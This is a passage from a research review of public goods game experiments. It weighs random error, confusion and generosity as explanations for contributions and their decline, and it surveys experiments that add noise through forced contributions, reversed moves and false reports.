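If a = 1, this is 1 − 1/1.718, or 42 percent. So a purely selfish population could give away 42 percent of its money through noise alone, which is close to what players often give in the first round. But this takes a lot of noise. In the 20-token game with m = 0.4, giving everything costs 12 tokens, so μ would also have to be 12, and players would be only 2.7 times as likely to choose a contribution near zero as one near 20.

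The next table shows the average gift in that game at lower noise levels, counting only whole tokens, which is why the first figure is slightly below 42 percent of 20. The last column gives the uniform tremble rate at which free riders would give the amount in the second column.

| μ (tokens) | Average gift, m = 0.4 | Average gift, m = 0.75 | Equivalent uniform ε, m = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
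| 12 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 82% |
| 6 | 6.6 | 8.5 | 66% |
| 3 | 4.2 | 7.1 | 42% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 12% |

Logit noise makes giving rise with m and a uniform tremble doesn't, so the well-known effect of m on contributions counts in favour of logit noise. More noise raises giving when m is below 1 and lowers it when m is above 1.

The model can also produce the familiar decline in contributions over rounds without any reduction in noise. This can happen when players start by contributing about half their endowment and keep adjusting toward whatever pays better, subject to random shocks. Anderson and colleagues showed that this process settles at the logit equilibrium, which is usually below the starting average. If the equilibrium is above that average, contributions should rise.

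### Noise and generosity together

A model with only random error predicts that group size has no effect on contributions. But in the experiments by Isaac, Walker and others that Anderson and colleagues analysed, average contributions with m = 0.3 were 6 percent in groups of four, 23 percent in groups of ten and 58 percent in groups of 40. Anderson and colleagues therefore added altruism to the model. Each player puts a weight α on every other player's earnings, which reduces the net cost of giving a token from 1 − m to 1 − m − αm(N − 1).

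Using the last five rounds of each ten-round game, they estimated that μ was 2.6 cents and α was 0.067. With the endowments in those games (62, 25 and 50 cents), these values imply average gifts of about 7, 19 and 63 percent. If α were zero and μ stayed the same, the predictions would be 6, 15 and 7 percent. Noise alone accounts for most of the giving in the small groups and almost none of the extra giving in the large ones. The altruism model also fails to match some of the data, because it predicts that larger groups give more at m = 0.75, and they didn't.

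Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, separated the two motives more directly. They gave 32 students 25 tokens each, worth 5 cents apiece if kept, and asked them to make decisions in ten games, one of which they would be paid for. Each token given returned 2 or 4 cents to the giver and 2 to 12 cents to each other group member, with the two amounts varied separately. Groups had two or four members. The students got no feedback between decisions, so they could not influence or respond to each other's behaviour.

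If people were selfish and gave only by mistake, contributions would depend only on the return to the giver. Goeree and colleagues estimated the noise parameter μ at 19 cents. At that level, mistakes alone would produce an average gift of 9.6 tokens when the giver got back 4 cents, and 5.4 tokens when the giver got back 2. The actual averages ranged from 6.7 to 14.5 tokens in the first case and from 4.9 to 10.5 in the second, and they were generally higher when other people gained more. Two of the averages were above 12.5 tokens, half the endowment, which mistakes by selfish people cannot produce at any μ.

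The best-fitting altruism weight was 0.10, meaning that a typical student would give up 10 cents for another person to receive a dollar. Individual estimates ranged from about −0.5 to 0.45, and three of the 32 students gave nothing in any game. Goeree and colleagues found no significant evidence of warm glow, the pleasure of giving regardless of how much good it does.

Palfrey and Prisbrey had found the reverse. The published version of their Caltech study, *Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments* (1997), reports warm glow that varied between people and was small on average. Anderson and colleagues think the disagreement is mostly an illusion. The Caltech estimates imply that people give whenever the loss is below about 2.2 points per token, while Anderson and colleagues' estimates imply that people give whenever the loss is below about 20 percent of the return. In Palfrey and Prisbrey's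 experiment, these rules disagreed at only three combinations of r and V, and in the clearest of these the choice was worth less than two cents.

Brandts and Schram (2001), in *Cooperation and Noise in Public Goods Experiments*, had players state in every round how much they would contribute at a range of prices. Errors alone could not explain the answers. The players fell into essentially two groups, those who cared only about their own earnings and those who also seemed to care about others. Some of the data suggested that members of the second group responded to one another. Brandts and Schram suggest that the interaction between the two groups may affect how contributions change over time.

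Noise and generosity both seem to be real, and neither can explain the other's effect on contributions. Fitting a tremble rate to ordinary contributions without accounting for generosity gives a rate that is far too high. Explaining the last-round contributions by Arechar and colleagues' players as free riders' mistakes requires a tremble rate of 46 percent, well above any measured in public goods games where errors and intentions can be distinguished.

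### Fewer errors with practice

People who play public goods games repeatedly make fewer errors. At Caltech, 64 percent of the ten-round records fitted a cut-point perfectly when players were new to a version of the game, and 75 percent did the second time they played it. New players gave when it cost them more than the whole group gained about as often as the 4 percent background error rate, but experienced players did so only once in 129 opportunities.

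In Barcelona, the average error rate relative to the selfish rule was about 24 percent for new players in reshuffled groups. Experience lowered the rate by 3.2 percentage points and staying in the same group lowered it by another 3.5. The rate also fell from round to round. These rates are higher than the individual rates above because they count every departure from the selfish cut-point as an error, including any that a player intended.

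Mu and colleagues, on the other hand, found that the students who guessed cages improved only negligibly between the first and last thirds of their judgements. Those students never learned whether they had been right, whereas players in a public goods game see the results every round. Feedback probably explains much of the difference, although a player can also solve a public goods game once and for all.

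Practice can change what people want to do as well as how accurately they do it. In one of Palfrey and Prisbrey's statistical models, the Caltech players' average cut-point was 1.64 times V when they were inexperienced and 1.40 when they were experienced. Their simpler count of violations gave 1.1, so the size of this change is uncertain.

### What a simulation should use

A tremble rate from the cage task can't be applied directly to a game with 21 possible contributions, because a random choice matches the intended one half the time in the cage task but only one time in 21 here. Using the cage task's 30 percent rate would make 29 percent of contributions wrong, twice the share of wrong judgements that El-Gamal and Grether found.

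The observed error rates are a better guide. Players at Caltech broke their rules in roughly 4 to 13 percent of decisions, most individual rates in Barcelona were below 20 percent, and the students in the cage task erred in about 15 percent of judgements. A reasonable central range for a uniform tremble rate in the 20-token game is therefore 5 to 15 percent, with 30 percent as an upper limit. A rate of 1 percent is also worth running, because even errors that rare destroyed much of the cooperation under the trigger rule. The rate could start near the top of the range and fall over the rounds.

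The measured values of μ are harder to convert because they are in money. Goeree and colleagues measured 19 cents, which is 15 percent of the endowment in their game. Anderson and colleagues' 2.6 cents is between 4 and 26 percent of the endowment, depending on the version, and around 4 to 10 percent in the games with m = 0.3. If noise grows in proportion to the endowment, which nobody has established, a μ of 1 to 3 tokens would suit the 20-token game. A μ of 3 and an α of 0.10 give an average contribution of 5.0 tokens at m = 0.4. That is close to the 4.63 tokens that Arechar and colleagues' laboratory players gave in the last round, but far below the 11.04 they gave in the first.

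A selfish logit rule would be a poor way to add errors to a model in which players copy one another, because it pulls every choice toward zero. The laboratory results support the claim that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. For someone trying to match the group, the minor mistakes are small departures from what the group gave. Whether errors are uniform or small makes a large difference when cooperation is high. If a player means to give 20 tokens, uniform trembles at ε = 10 percent reduce the fund by an average of 1 token per choice, whereas errors at the same rate that miss by 3 tokens on average reduce it by 0.3.

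## Experiments that separate mistakes from the wish to cooperate

The estimates in the previous section rest on assumptions about what players meant to do. Experimenters can rely less on these assumptions by changing the game so that neither kindness nor strategy gives anyone a reason to contribute, and measuring how much people still give. These contributions are presumably mistakes. If mistakes make up much of early giving, contributions may fall over the rounds because players stop making them, and errors would be raising cooperation rather than lowering it.

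### Giving to computers

In 1995 the economist James Andreoni paid players by rank. The lowest contributor in each group of five earned 95 cents, the next lowest 87 cents, and so on. The prizes were fixed, so contributions couldn't make the group richer. Andreoni attributed contributions in this game to confusion and concluded that confusion and kindness were about equally important. But the ranking made the instructions harder to follow, and in the later rounds of the ordinary game many contributions could have come from either one.

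Houser and Kurzban used a simpler design in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002). Twenty students at the University of Arizona played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with 50 tokens a round and m = 0.5. Another 32 students played the same game with three computers as partners. Before each round, these students learned how much the computers would give in total and read a reminder that their own choice couldn't change it. The computers gave what three average members of the human groups had given in the same round. The table gives contributions as a share of the endowment.

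| Partners | Round 1 | Round 10 | All rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three people | 62% | 51% | 52.8% |
| Three computers | 46% | 14% | 28.6% |
| Difference (points) | 16 | 37 | 24.2 |

Students gave 54 percent as much when they played with computers as when they played with people, so Houser and Kurzban attribute about half of all giving to confusion. They also attribute the whole decline in giving to confusion, because giving fell by 32 points with computers and by only 11 with people.

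The conclusion about the decline is weaker. It assumes that confusion was the same in both conditions, which would mean that giving for other reasons more than doubled during the game, from 16 to 37 percent of the endowment. It seems more likely that confusion faded faster with computers, because students who already knew what their partners would give could easily see how their own choice affected their earnings. Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that the incentives may have been clearer in that condition. If so, some of the human groups' giving in round 10 still came from confusion, and learning explains less of the decline. The human condition also had only five groups, whose contributions fell by about 20 percent over the game, compared with about 50 percent in Andreoni's ordinary game.

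Some students may have given to the computers on purpose, to save the experimenters money, to avoid looking greedy, or because they didn't believe the instructions. Giving a token cost half a cent, so the average student in the computer condition lost only about 72 cents over ten rounds.

The contribution tables that Fischbacher and Gächter used raise the same question. About half of people give more when the others give more, a result that has been replicated many times, according to Katuščák and Miklánek's *De-biasing the Measurement of Conditional Cooperation* (2025). But *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* describes studies by Ferraro and Vossler and by Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West in which people filled in these tables for games against computers. About half still looked like conditional cooperators, although nobody else could benefit and everyone had answered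 questions meant to check their understanding. In the study by Burton-Chellew and colleagues, these people were more likely than free riders to misunderstand the game. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) warns against reading such tables as a measure of kindness.

Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain all conditional giving. When researchers varied the payoffs, conditional cooperators matched the others' contributions only if doing so raised the group's total earnings. A player who didn't understand how the fund worked would be unlikely to make that distinction.

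### When giving everything pays best

An experiment published in 2010 reversed the boundary effect by changing the payoffs so that each player earned the most by giving everything. Selfish players and kind players should then both give their full endowment, and any error lowers the total contributed. Players gave more than in the ordinary game but still did not give everything.

Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (2021), pooled ten such games with 255 participants. Players began by giving 66 percent on average. If they had all meant to give everything and fell short only through random errors, they would have had to make those errors on 68 percent of their choices. The background error rate at Caltech was only 4 percent, so a fixed error rate that people carry from one game to another does not explain why players gave less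 than everything in these ten games.

Rivalry could also explain the shortfall. Suppose m is 1.2. A player who keeps a token loses 0.2 on balance, but everyone else loses 1.2, so the player ends up one token further ahead of each of them. Participants in the 2010 experiment saw the other members of their group as competitors. Rivalry lowers contributions in the ordinary game too, so the 34-point shortfall can't be used to estimate how much error adds there. The shortfall does rule out the idea that most people simply want to help the group, since players in these games give up nothing by helping it.

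### Learning from one's own earnings

A player who starts out confused can learn from experience, but the other players' contributions make it harder to see how giving affects one's own earnings. In the four-player game with 20 tokens and m = 0.4, giving everything instead of nothing costs a player 12 tokens, while the others' contributions can add anything from 0 to 24 tokens to that player's earnings. Someone who gives more in a round when the others happen to be generous will often earn more and may conclude that giving is profitable.

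Burton-Chellew and West measure how much of the possible range of earnings depends on the player's own choice, and call it influence:

influence = |1 − m| / (|1 − m| + m(N − 1)).

Here it is 12/(12 + 24), or 33 percent. Influence falls as the group grows and as m approaches 1, so if players learn from their earnings, contributions should decline more slowly in both cases.

They first tested this on 216 people who didn't know they were playing a public goods game. Each participant put coins into a "black box" for 16 rounds and saw how many came out. Participants were told that the output depended partly on the input and partly on chance, but the "chance" part was really what the other group members had put in. At most five participants suspected that other people were involved.

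| Group size | m | Influence | Contributions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | Fell from 46% to 15% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | Ended just above 50% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | Ended just above 50% |

People who knew nothing about the game or each other thus produced the familiar decline when influence was high, but on average showed no sign of learning when it was low. A later study, *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, found learning in groups of 12 and at m = 0.8, so low influence seems to slow learning rather than prevent it.

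Burton-Chellew and West then collected 237 ordinary public goods games from 129 published studies with 17,940 participants. Contributions started at 49 percent on average and fell by 2.4 points a round, and they fell faster in games with more influence. The formula also fits the experiment by Isaac, Walker and Thomas, in which contributions fell steeply at m = 0.3 and barely changed at m = 0.75. Influence at m = 0.3 was 44 percent in groups of four and 21 percent in groups of ten, compared with 10 and 4 percent at m = 0.75.

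Influence mattered less in games that showed players what the other members had earned. In any round, members who give less earn more, so a player who can compare earnings doesn't need to learn by trial and error. Contributions also generally fell sooner in these games. Players who already understood the payoffs would have gained nothing from this information.

Kind players could produce a similar pattern. In the model by Anderson and colleagues, which combines noise with altruism, people also give more when m or the group is larger, which would slow the decline. Burton-Chellew and West tested four versions of the idea that players are more patient when giving does more good, along with several measures of unfairness, and all of them predicted the decline less well than influence did. But their data are averages for each round, which can't show whether individual players were learning or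 reacting to one another. *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* compared rules for individual behaviour, and the best fit was a rule in which players try to raise their own income.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, ran the most direct test. They put 616 participants in Lausanne into fixed groups of four for nine rounds of the usual game (20 tokens, m = 0.4) and varied only what players saw after each round. Of these groups, 21 saw nothing, 53 saw what the other members had given, 40 saw only their own earnings, and 40 saw both.

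Contributions fell more when players saw their own earnings. This information should make no difference to players who understand the game and know what the others gave, because they can work out their earnings themselves. Seeing what others gave had little or no effect, although conditional cooperators would need that information to become disappointed.

This is strong evidence against the view that disappointment alone drives the decline, which Fischbacher and Gächter attribute to people matching others' contributions imperfectly. It is weaker evidence that the players were confused, because people who know that giving lowers their earnings may still give less after seeing the loss on the screen every round. The earnings-only condition also leaves players some social information. A player who gives 10 tokens and earns 26 can calculate that the other three gave 30 in total.

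### Telling players the answer

If players give because they don't know that giving lowers their own earnings, telling them so should reduce contributions. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher tested this in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* with 93 students in Munich, who played in groups of three with 20 points and m = 0.5. About half received the standard instructions. The rest also read that they would earn most by giving nothing, whatever the other members did, and why. The extra text also explained that the group would earn most if everybody gave everything, and that a member who gave more than the others would end up with less than they did.

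| | Standard instructions | Best strategies explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 48 | 45 |
| Control questions answered correctly | 75% | 81% |
| Conditional cooperators | 60% | 67% |
| Free riders | 13% | 18% |
| Single contribution, before the repeated game | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| Average contribution over ten rounds | 9.1 | 7.5 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Granulo and colleagues conclude that confusion is unlikely to explain the usual pattern of cooperation. Students who had just read that giving nothing would earn them the most still gave 37 percent of their endowment.

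The experiment is too small to show that confusion has no effect. The explanation lowered contributions by an estimated 1.7 points over ten rounds, but the regression's standard error implies a 95 percent interval from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 2.2. If 54 percent of the standard group's giving had been confusion, as Houser and Kurzban's figures suggest, and the explanation had removed all of it, contributions would have fallen by 4.9 points, which is within the interval but close to its 5.5-point limit.

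It is also unclear how much students learned from the explanation, since the informed students answered the control questions only slightly better. Either there was little confusion to begin with, or the extra paragraph didn't remove most of it.

The experiments with computers and the experiment with explanations could both be right. Students who played with computers, which removes kindness as a motive but leaves confusion, gave 54 percent of the usual amount. Students who received an explanation, which removes some or all of the confusion but leaves kindness, gave 82 percent. These figures add up to more than 100 percent. The sum is only a rough guide because the experiments were different and used different students, but it would make sense if many people misunderstand the game and still want to contribute once they understand it. About half of giving may then involve some confusion, while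 correcting that confusion would reduce giving by much less than half.

Burton-Chellew argues that researchers are inconsistent because they accept that people make mistakes when choosing for themselves, but many assume that people who give money away meant to. Estimates of how many players are confused vary widely with the method. Early studies put it at around half, and more recent ones that used contribution tables put it between 4 and 10 percent. The studies with computers suggest that the tables miss a lot of confusion.

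If contributions decline because players learn that giving costs them money, they should decline more slowly among students who already know this. After Granulo and colleagues controlled for what players expected of one another, contributions fell by 0.23 points a round in the standard group and 0.16 in the informed group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *The stability of conditional cooperation* argues that changes in these expectations cannot explain the whole decline either.

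Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that learning is not the only cause. The borrowing groups that Sabin and colleagues followed paid more reliably again whenever a new loan began, though people who had learned that shirking pays would have no reason to forget it then. In interviews, borrowers described becoming "relaxed" or "tired of paying", and groups often lost access to further credit after repaying part of a loan, which benefited nobody. Such lapses become more common over time and reduce cooperation, whereas confusion in the laboratory declines over time, and some of the giving declines with it. However, because of the repayment threshold, a borrower's lapse could cost far more than a laboratory player's.

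### Slips in carrying out a strategy

A player can understand the payoffs perfectly and still fail to follow a plan from round to round. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2022) measured this with students and online workers who played many repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a computer. Participants knew the computer would follow the grim trigger rule, cooperating until they defected and then defecting until the game ended.

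Each player earned 75 points in a round if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 120 and the cooperator 15. The game continued after each round with a known probability δ. Always cooperating earned 75/(1 − δ) on average, and always defecting earned 120 + 30δ/(1 − δ). A player should therefore have cooperated in every round if δ was above 0.5 and never cooperated if it was below. Because the partner was a machine that followed a publicly known rule, generosity and doubts about the other player could hardly matter.

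Only 2 percent of the students and 1 percent of the online workers made the best choice every time. Most participants responded to δ in the right direction, and first-round cooperation among students rose from 10 percent at δ = 0.1 to 76 percent at δ = 0.7. But they cooperated in 48 percent of first rounds overall, when the best strategy was to cooperate in 33 percent.

Independent slips can't explain these results. If every student had made the wrong choice 8 percent of the time, about 2 percent would have got all 48 choices right, which matches what happened. But about a quarter would have made no more than two errors, and only 5 percent did. Most of the wrong choices must have come from people who were consistently not following the theory.

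One of the departures, cooperating again after defecting, looks like a plain mistake. Once a player defects, the computer never cooperates again, so a player who returns to cooperation earns 15 instead of 30 and gains nothing later. More than half of the participants made this mistake at least once, and about a quarter of the students made it in three or more games. It became rarer with experience, and people who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection made it less often.

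Another common departure, which became more frequent with experience, was to cooperate for several rounds and then defect, apparently because participants guessed that the game was about to end. Duffy and colleagues call this "sniping". It can't be the best plan when the chance of continuing is the same after every round, but people with higher test scores did it more. Eugenio Proto and colleagues had earlier treated defection straight after mutual cooperation as an error in carrying out a strategy. If some of it is sniping, their method overestimates the tremble rate.

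Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, studied errors in games between people. They gave 214 participants in Heidelberg a reasoning test. Two days later, the participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners, in sessions of only high scorers, only low scorers, or a mix of both. After each round, there was a 75 percent chance of another.

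Their model separates two ways of failing to follow a strategy. In an error of action, which corresponds to Selten's tremble, a player knows what the strategy requires but chooses the wrong move, probably through carelessness. In an error of transition, the player loses track of what the strategy requires at that point, probably because of limited working memory. Errors of transition can last longer. Suppose a member of a four-player public goods group means to withhold for two rounds after a failure and then give again. An error of action changes one contribution, but if the player loses count, the withholding may continue for several extra rounds.

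Participants with lower scores made more errors. In the groups where errors were more common, players used harsher strategies, and high scorers in mixed sessions were less likely to return to cooperation after a partner had defected. Errors can therefore reduce cooperation both directly, as defections, and indirectly, by changing the strategies people adopt. Mixed sessions nevertheless had more cooperation overall than separate ones, because low scorers learned to cooperate from high scorers. Low scorers earned more in the mixed sessions, and high scorers earned less.

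This seems to contradict Choi and Huhh, whose model favours more tolerant rules when errors are frequent. But they compared the cooperative rules that an established group could keep, while the players in Heidelberg were still choosing between cooperating and defecting, with partners they had never met. Always defecting also requires no memory, which may attract people who lose track easily.

### Telling confusion from trembles

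Confusion shrinks as players learn the payoffs, while trembles continue as long as people choose by hand. A researcher could look for both in the same data. The table describes players in the 20-token game who care only about their own earnings.

| Evidence | Confusion | Uniform trembles at ε = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average contribution over the rounds | High at first, then falls | About 1 token in every round |
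| Round after an unusually large gift | Often another gift | Nothing, nine times in ten |
| Players start to see their earnings | Contributions fall faster | No change |
| Experimenter explains the best strategy | Contributions fall | No change |
| Giving everything pays best | Starts well below 20, may rise slowly | About 19 tokens in every round |

A stable average contribution isn't enough to identify trembles. In the black-box games with low influence, contributions stayed near half the endowment for 16 rounds, even though participants did not understand what they were doing. The round after a large contribution is more informative, but a confused player who tries out different amounts will look much like one who trembles. Experienced players with computer partners offer a clearer test, because they have had time to learn and their contributions benefit no other person.

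Houser and Kurzban's last round comes close to that test. Students who had played nine rounds with computers still gave 14 percent of their endowment. If uniform trembles caused all of that giving, ε would be 28 percent, so the true rate was probably lower. At the other extreme, experienced players at Caltech almost never made gifts that cost them more than the whole group gained. If ε were 10 percent, trembles would account for 5 of the 46 percentage points that students gave the computers in the first round and 5 of the 14 in the last. Almost all of the decline would then come from fading confusion, and a simulation that represents early giving as a high tremble rate would keep producing those gifts long after real players had stopped.

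## Experiments that add noise on purpose

An experimenter can program the computer to add errors to players' decisions at a known rate, instead of estimating how often players make mistakes on their own. Some groups play with these added errors and others play without them. If the experimenter assigns the groups at random, any consistent difference between them must come from the added errors.

To answer Pereda's question, an experiment would need to add errors that both raise and lower contributions, at several different rates, in a plain linear public goods game without punishment. No published experiment seems to have done this. In the closest one, the computer sometimes forced players to give everything. Other experimenters have reversed moves in two-player games. Most have left contributions unchanged and added errors to what players see or to the effects of punishment.

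### Forced contributions

In *May The Forcing Be With You*, Battiston, Chollete and Harrison (2022) had 156 people play 30 rounds online in fixed groups of three, with $10 a round and m = 0.5. In about two thirds of the groups, the computer sometimes replaced a player's choice with a contribution of the full $10. Each player had a 10 percent chance of this per round in some groups and a 20 percent chance in others, and it never happened to two members of a group at once. Everyone then learned whose contribution the computer had forced, but not what that person had meant to give.

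Forcing amounts to a tremble that always ends in a full contribution, so it raises giving even if nobody reacts. It raised the average contribution by $1.57, and about half of that ($0.77) was extra money players gave by choice. Groups with and without forcing started at about the same level. Intended contributions then fell by 6.5 cents a round without forcing, or nearly $2 over the game, but by less than a cent a round with it. Doubling the forcing rate from 10 to 20 percent didn't raise intended contributions any further.

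The increase in intended giving is only just statistically significant. Battiston and colleagues accounted for similarities among one person's choices, but not for group members' influence on each other. With only 52 groups, the real uncertainty is probably larger than they report.

After the computer forced someone to give, that person meant to give about 26 cents less in the next round, while the other two members each gave about 20 cents more. Overall, the group gained slightly. Someone who only wants everyone to earn the same should respond to a forced contribution exactly as to a voluntary one, and someone who only wants to reward cooperative decisions should ignore it. The players were in between, responding to forced contributions much more weakly than to voluntary ones.

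Uniform trembles also raise low contributions, so they might slow the usual decline in the same way. But they lower high contributions too, and forcing provides no evidence about the effect of doing that.

### Reversed moves and visible intentions

Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, studied errors in both directions, but only in pairs. Their 338 participants at Harvard played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of another round after each one. Cooperating gave the partner either 1.5 or 4 times what it cost the player, as in a two-player public goods game with m = 0.6 or 0.8. In most sessions, the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. Some players then saw only their partner's actual move, and others also saw the intended one. The table gives the cooperation rates in the last four games of each session.

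| Condition | Benefit 1.5 times the cost | Benefit 4 times the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No errors | 49% | 78% |
| Errors, intentions hidden | 32% | 59% |
| Errors, intentions visible | 60% | 75% |

Hidden errors reduced cooperation by about a third when the benefit was low and by a quarter when it was high. Players who could see intentions cooperated about as much as players in games without errors, even though the computer still reversed one move in eight. Most of the harm therefore came from players' inability to tell an accident from a deliberate defection. When a partner's action and intention differed, players who could see both matched the intention 82 percent of the time.

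The decline in the average combines two opposing changes. With hidden errors, the estimated share of players who always defected rose from 18 to 29 percent at the low benefit and from 7 to 23 percent at the high benefit. But the players who cooperated became more tolerant of defection, as theories of repeated play with errors suggest. At the high benefit, 81 percent of the cooperative strategies overlooked at least one defection, compared with 47 percent without errors.

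Hidden errors also seem to have made the game harder to learn. Over successive games, players became more likely to cooperate in the first round when there were no errors or when intentions were visible, but not when intentions were hidden. Rand and colleagues estimated that players departed from their own strategies 9 to 10 percent of the time with hidden errors and 5 to 6 percent of the time without errors, not counting the moves that the computer reversed.

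The same researchers had already tested three error probabilities in an earlier experiment with 384 students, described in *Social Environment Shapes the Speed of Cooperation*. Those students also played in pairs. Hidden errors would probably do more harm in a group of four cooperators. With an error rate of one in eight, at least one of a player's three partners would defect by accident in 33 percent of rounds.

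Both Battiston and colleagues and Rand and colleagues found that errors did little or no harm when everyone could recognise them as errors. A group could try to protect itself against slips by making them visible, for example by letting members report typing mistakes. But a free rider could falsely report a mistake, whereas in both experiments the computer supplied the information and players had no reason to doubt it.

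### Giving one coin more

When players can't see each other's intentions, a little generosity may prevent cooperation from breaking down. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002) tested this in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* with a two-player game in which each player had ten coins a round. A coin was worth twice as much to the partner as to its owner, which corresponds to m = 2/3. The 184 participants whose data they analysed played 53 rounds with a computer program presented as another person.

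The program gave six coins at first. After that, it either matched the participant's last gift or gave one coin more. In some conditions, the computer removed two coins from a gift in 8 of the 53 rounds. Participants knew that this could happen and that the recipient would not learn why the gift was smaller. The table shows the average number of coins that participants meant to give.

| Program's rule | No noise | Noise in both players' gifts | Noise in the participant's gifts | Noise in the program's gifts |
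| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match the last gift | 7.63 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 4.60 |
| Match it and add one coin | 6.77 | 6.81 | 6.57 | 6.30 |

Under exact matching, removing two coins in every sixth or seventh round cut giving by about a third. Under a generous rule that gave one extra coin, noise made no significant difference. Without noise, the generous rule did no better than exact matching, so the extra coin helped only by protecting against errors.

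Generosity works because it lets both sides recover from an error. Suppose both sides are giving ten coins, the participant matches whatever the partner gives, and the computer takes two coins from the participant's gift. A partner who matches exactly then gives eight coins, the participant gives eight in return, and the loss persists. A generous partner gives nine, the participant gives nine, and the partner then gives ten. The loss is gone after three rounds, and the next error is at least three rounds away.

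The average gift under the generous rule stayed the same, but the distribution of gifts seems to have changed. The program could add a coin only if the participant had given fewer than ten. The share of rounds in which it did so implies that participants gave all ten coins in about 60 percent of rounds without noise but in 11 to 26 percent with noise. The removed coins could account for at most 15 percentage points of that drop.

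Van Lange and colleagues' results don't show that generosity would work in a group. The partner was a computer program that couldn't be discouraged, and the errors were small and only reduced gifts. In a group of four, a member who gives one token more than the average raises the others' average by only a third of a token, so one generous person would repair the damage much more slowly than one in a pair would.

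### Wrong information about others

Players can also misjudge one another even when every move goes as intended. In *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Evans and Sesmero, 2022), pairs played a game that continued after each round with a probability of 0.9. In one condition, the computer raised or lowered each player's payoff by a random amount. Players had to work out what their partner had done from their own payoff and a vague signal about their partner's payoff.

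In Evans and Sesmero's numerical example, a cooperator earns 48 points if the partner also cooperates and 13 if the partner defects, plus a random amount between −24 and 24. A payoff above 37 means the partner cooperated, and one below 24 means the partner defected. About 27 percent of payoffs fall in between. A player who guessed at random in those cases would be wrong in roughly one round in seven overall, close to the error rate that Rand and colleagues used.

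Players cooperated less when random payoffs could hide a player's move. With accurate information, most of them used tit-for-tat. With random payoffs, more of them always defected, and those who responded to their partner mostly used the unforgiving grim trigger. Evans and Sesmero suggest two reasons: players worried that they were missing defections, and they expected their own to go unnoticed.

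The rise in unconditional defection agrees with Rand and colleagues' results, but the remaining players were harsh, while the cooperators at Harvard became more lenient. The payoffs don't obviously explain the difference, because the benefit of cooperation in Evans and Sesmero's example is 2.9 times the cost, between the two ratios used at Harvard. Cooperation also doesn't always fall when information is poor. *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error* (Markussen, Putterman and Wang, 2017) cites an experiment by Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette in which pairs cooperated about as much with inaccurate signals as with accurate ones.

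The best evidence on groups comes from Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*. Their 339 students in Sydney played 50 rounds in fixed groups of three, with m = 0.5, and could contribute either all or none of their 20 tokens. In half of the conditions, a contributor had a 10 percent chance of being reported as a free rider, while actual free riders were always reported correctly. Battiston and colleagues say this experiment occasionally reversed choices, but it only changed the reports.

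Some of these groups had no way to punish anyone, so they test the effect of observation errors in a nearly plain public goods game. Players gave in 28 percent of rounds when reports were accurate and in 20 percent when some were false. With 19 groups in each condition, a difference this large would arise by chance about half the time even if false reports had no effect. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a drop of more than a quarter from no effect. Cooperation was also low even with accurate reports, which left less room for errors to reduce it.

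### Punishing people on false evidence

In the other groups in Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, members could punish another member after each round by paying up to 5 tokens to reduce that member's earnings. Each token spent destroyed 3 of the punished member's tokens under regular punishment and 6 under strong punishment.

| Punishment | Average gift, accurate reports | Average gift, 10% false reports | Earnings, accurate reports | Earnings, 10% false reports |
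| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.59 | 4.04 | 22.80 | 22.02 |
| Regular | 12.40 | 9.60 | 23.66 | 19.10 |
| Strong | 17.61 | 16.04 | 25.45 | 23.48 |

False reports lowered average gifts in every row, but the difference was statistically significant only for strong punishment, where players still gave 80 percent of the time. The effect on earnings was larger. Under regular punishment, players with false reports earned 19.10 tokens a round, less than the 20 they would have kept if nobody had given or punished.

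Lower contributions explain only about 1.4 of the 4.6 tokens that players lost, because the average gift fell by 2.8 tokens and each token given adds half a token to average earnings. Players also spent 0.81 more tokens a round on punishment. Each of those tokens cost the group up to 4 tokens, counting what it destroyed, so the extra punishment accounts for up to about 3.2 tokens of the loss. Cooperation survived the errors, but players lost more by sustaining it than they gained from it.

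Ambrus and Greiner found that contributors who received punishment were less likely to give in the next round. False reports made this more common and also weakened the effect of regular punishment on real free riders, who may have reasoned that they could be punished even if they gave.

Van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens (2017), in *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game*, tested whether groups could avoid punishing innocent members by requiring several people to agree on a punishment. Players in groups of six played a series of one-shot games with m = 0.4, each choosing whether to contribute all or none of their 20 tokens. With noise, each player had a 20 percent chance of seeing any other member's choice wrongly, whether or not that member had contributed. These errors were independent, so one member could see a contributor where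 another saw a free rider.

Errors in both directions do less harm in a divided group than in a cooperative one. If half the members give, the errors cancel out and players see about the right number of contributors. If 90 percent give, players see only 74 percent giving. Van Miltenburg and colleagues expected cooperation to start near one half, so they assumed that noise wouldn't matter when players couldn't punish.

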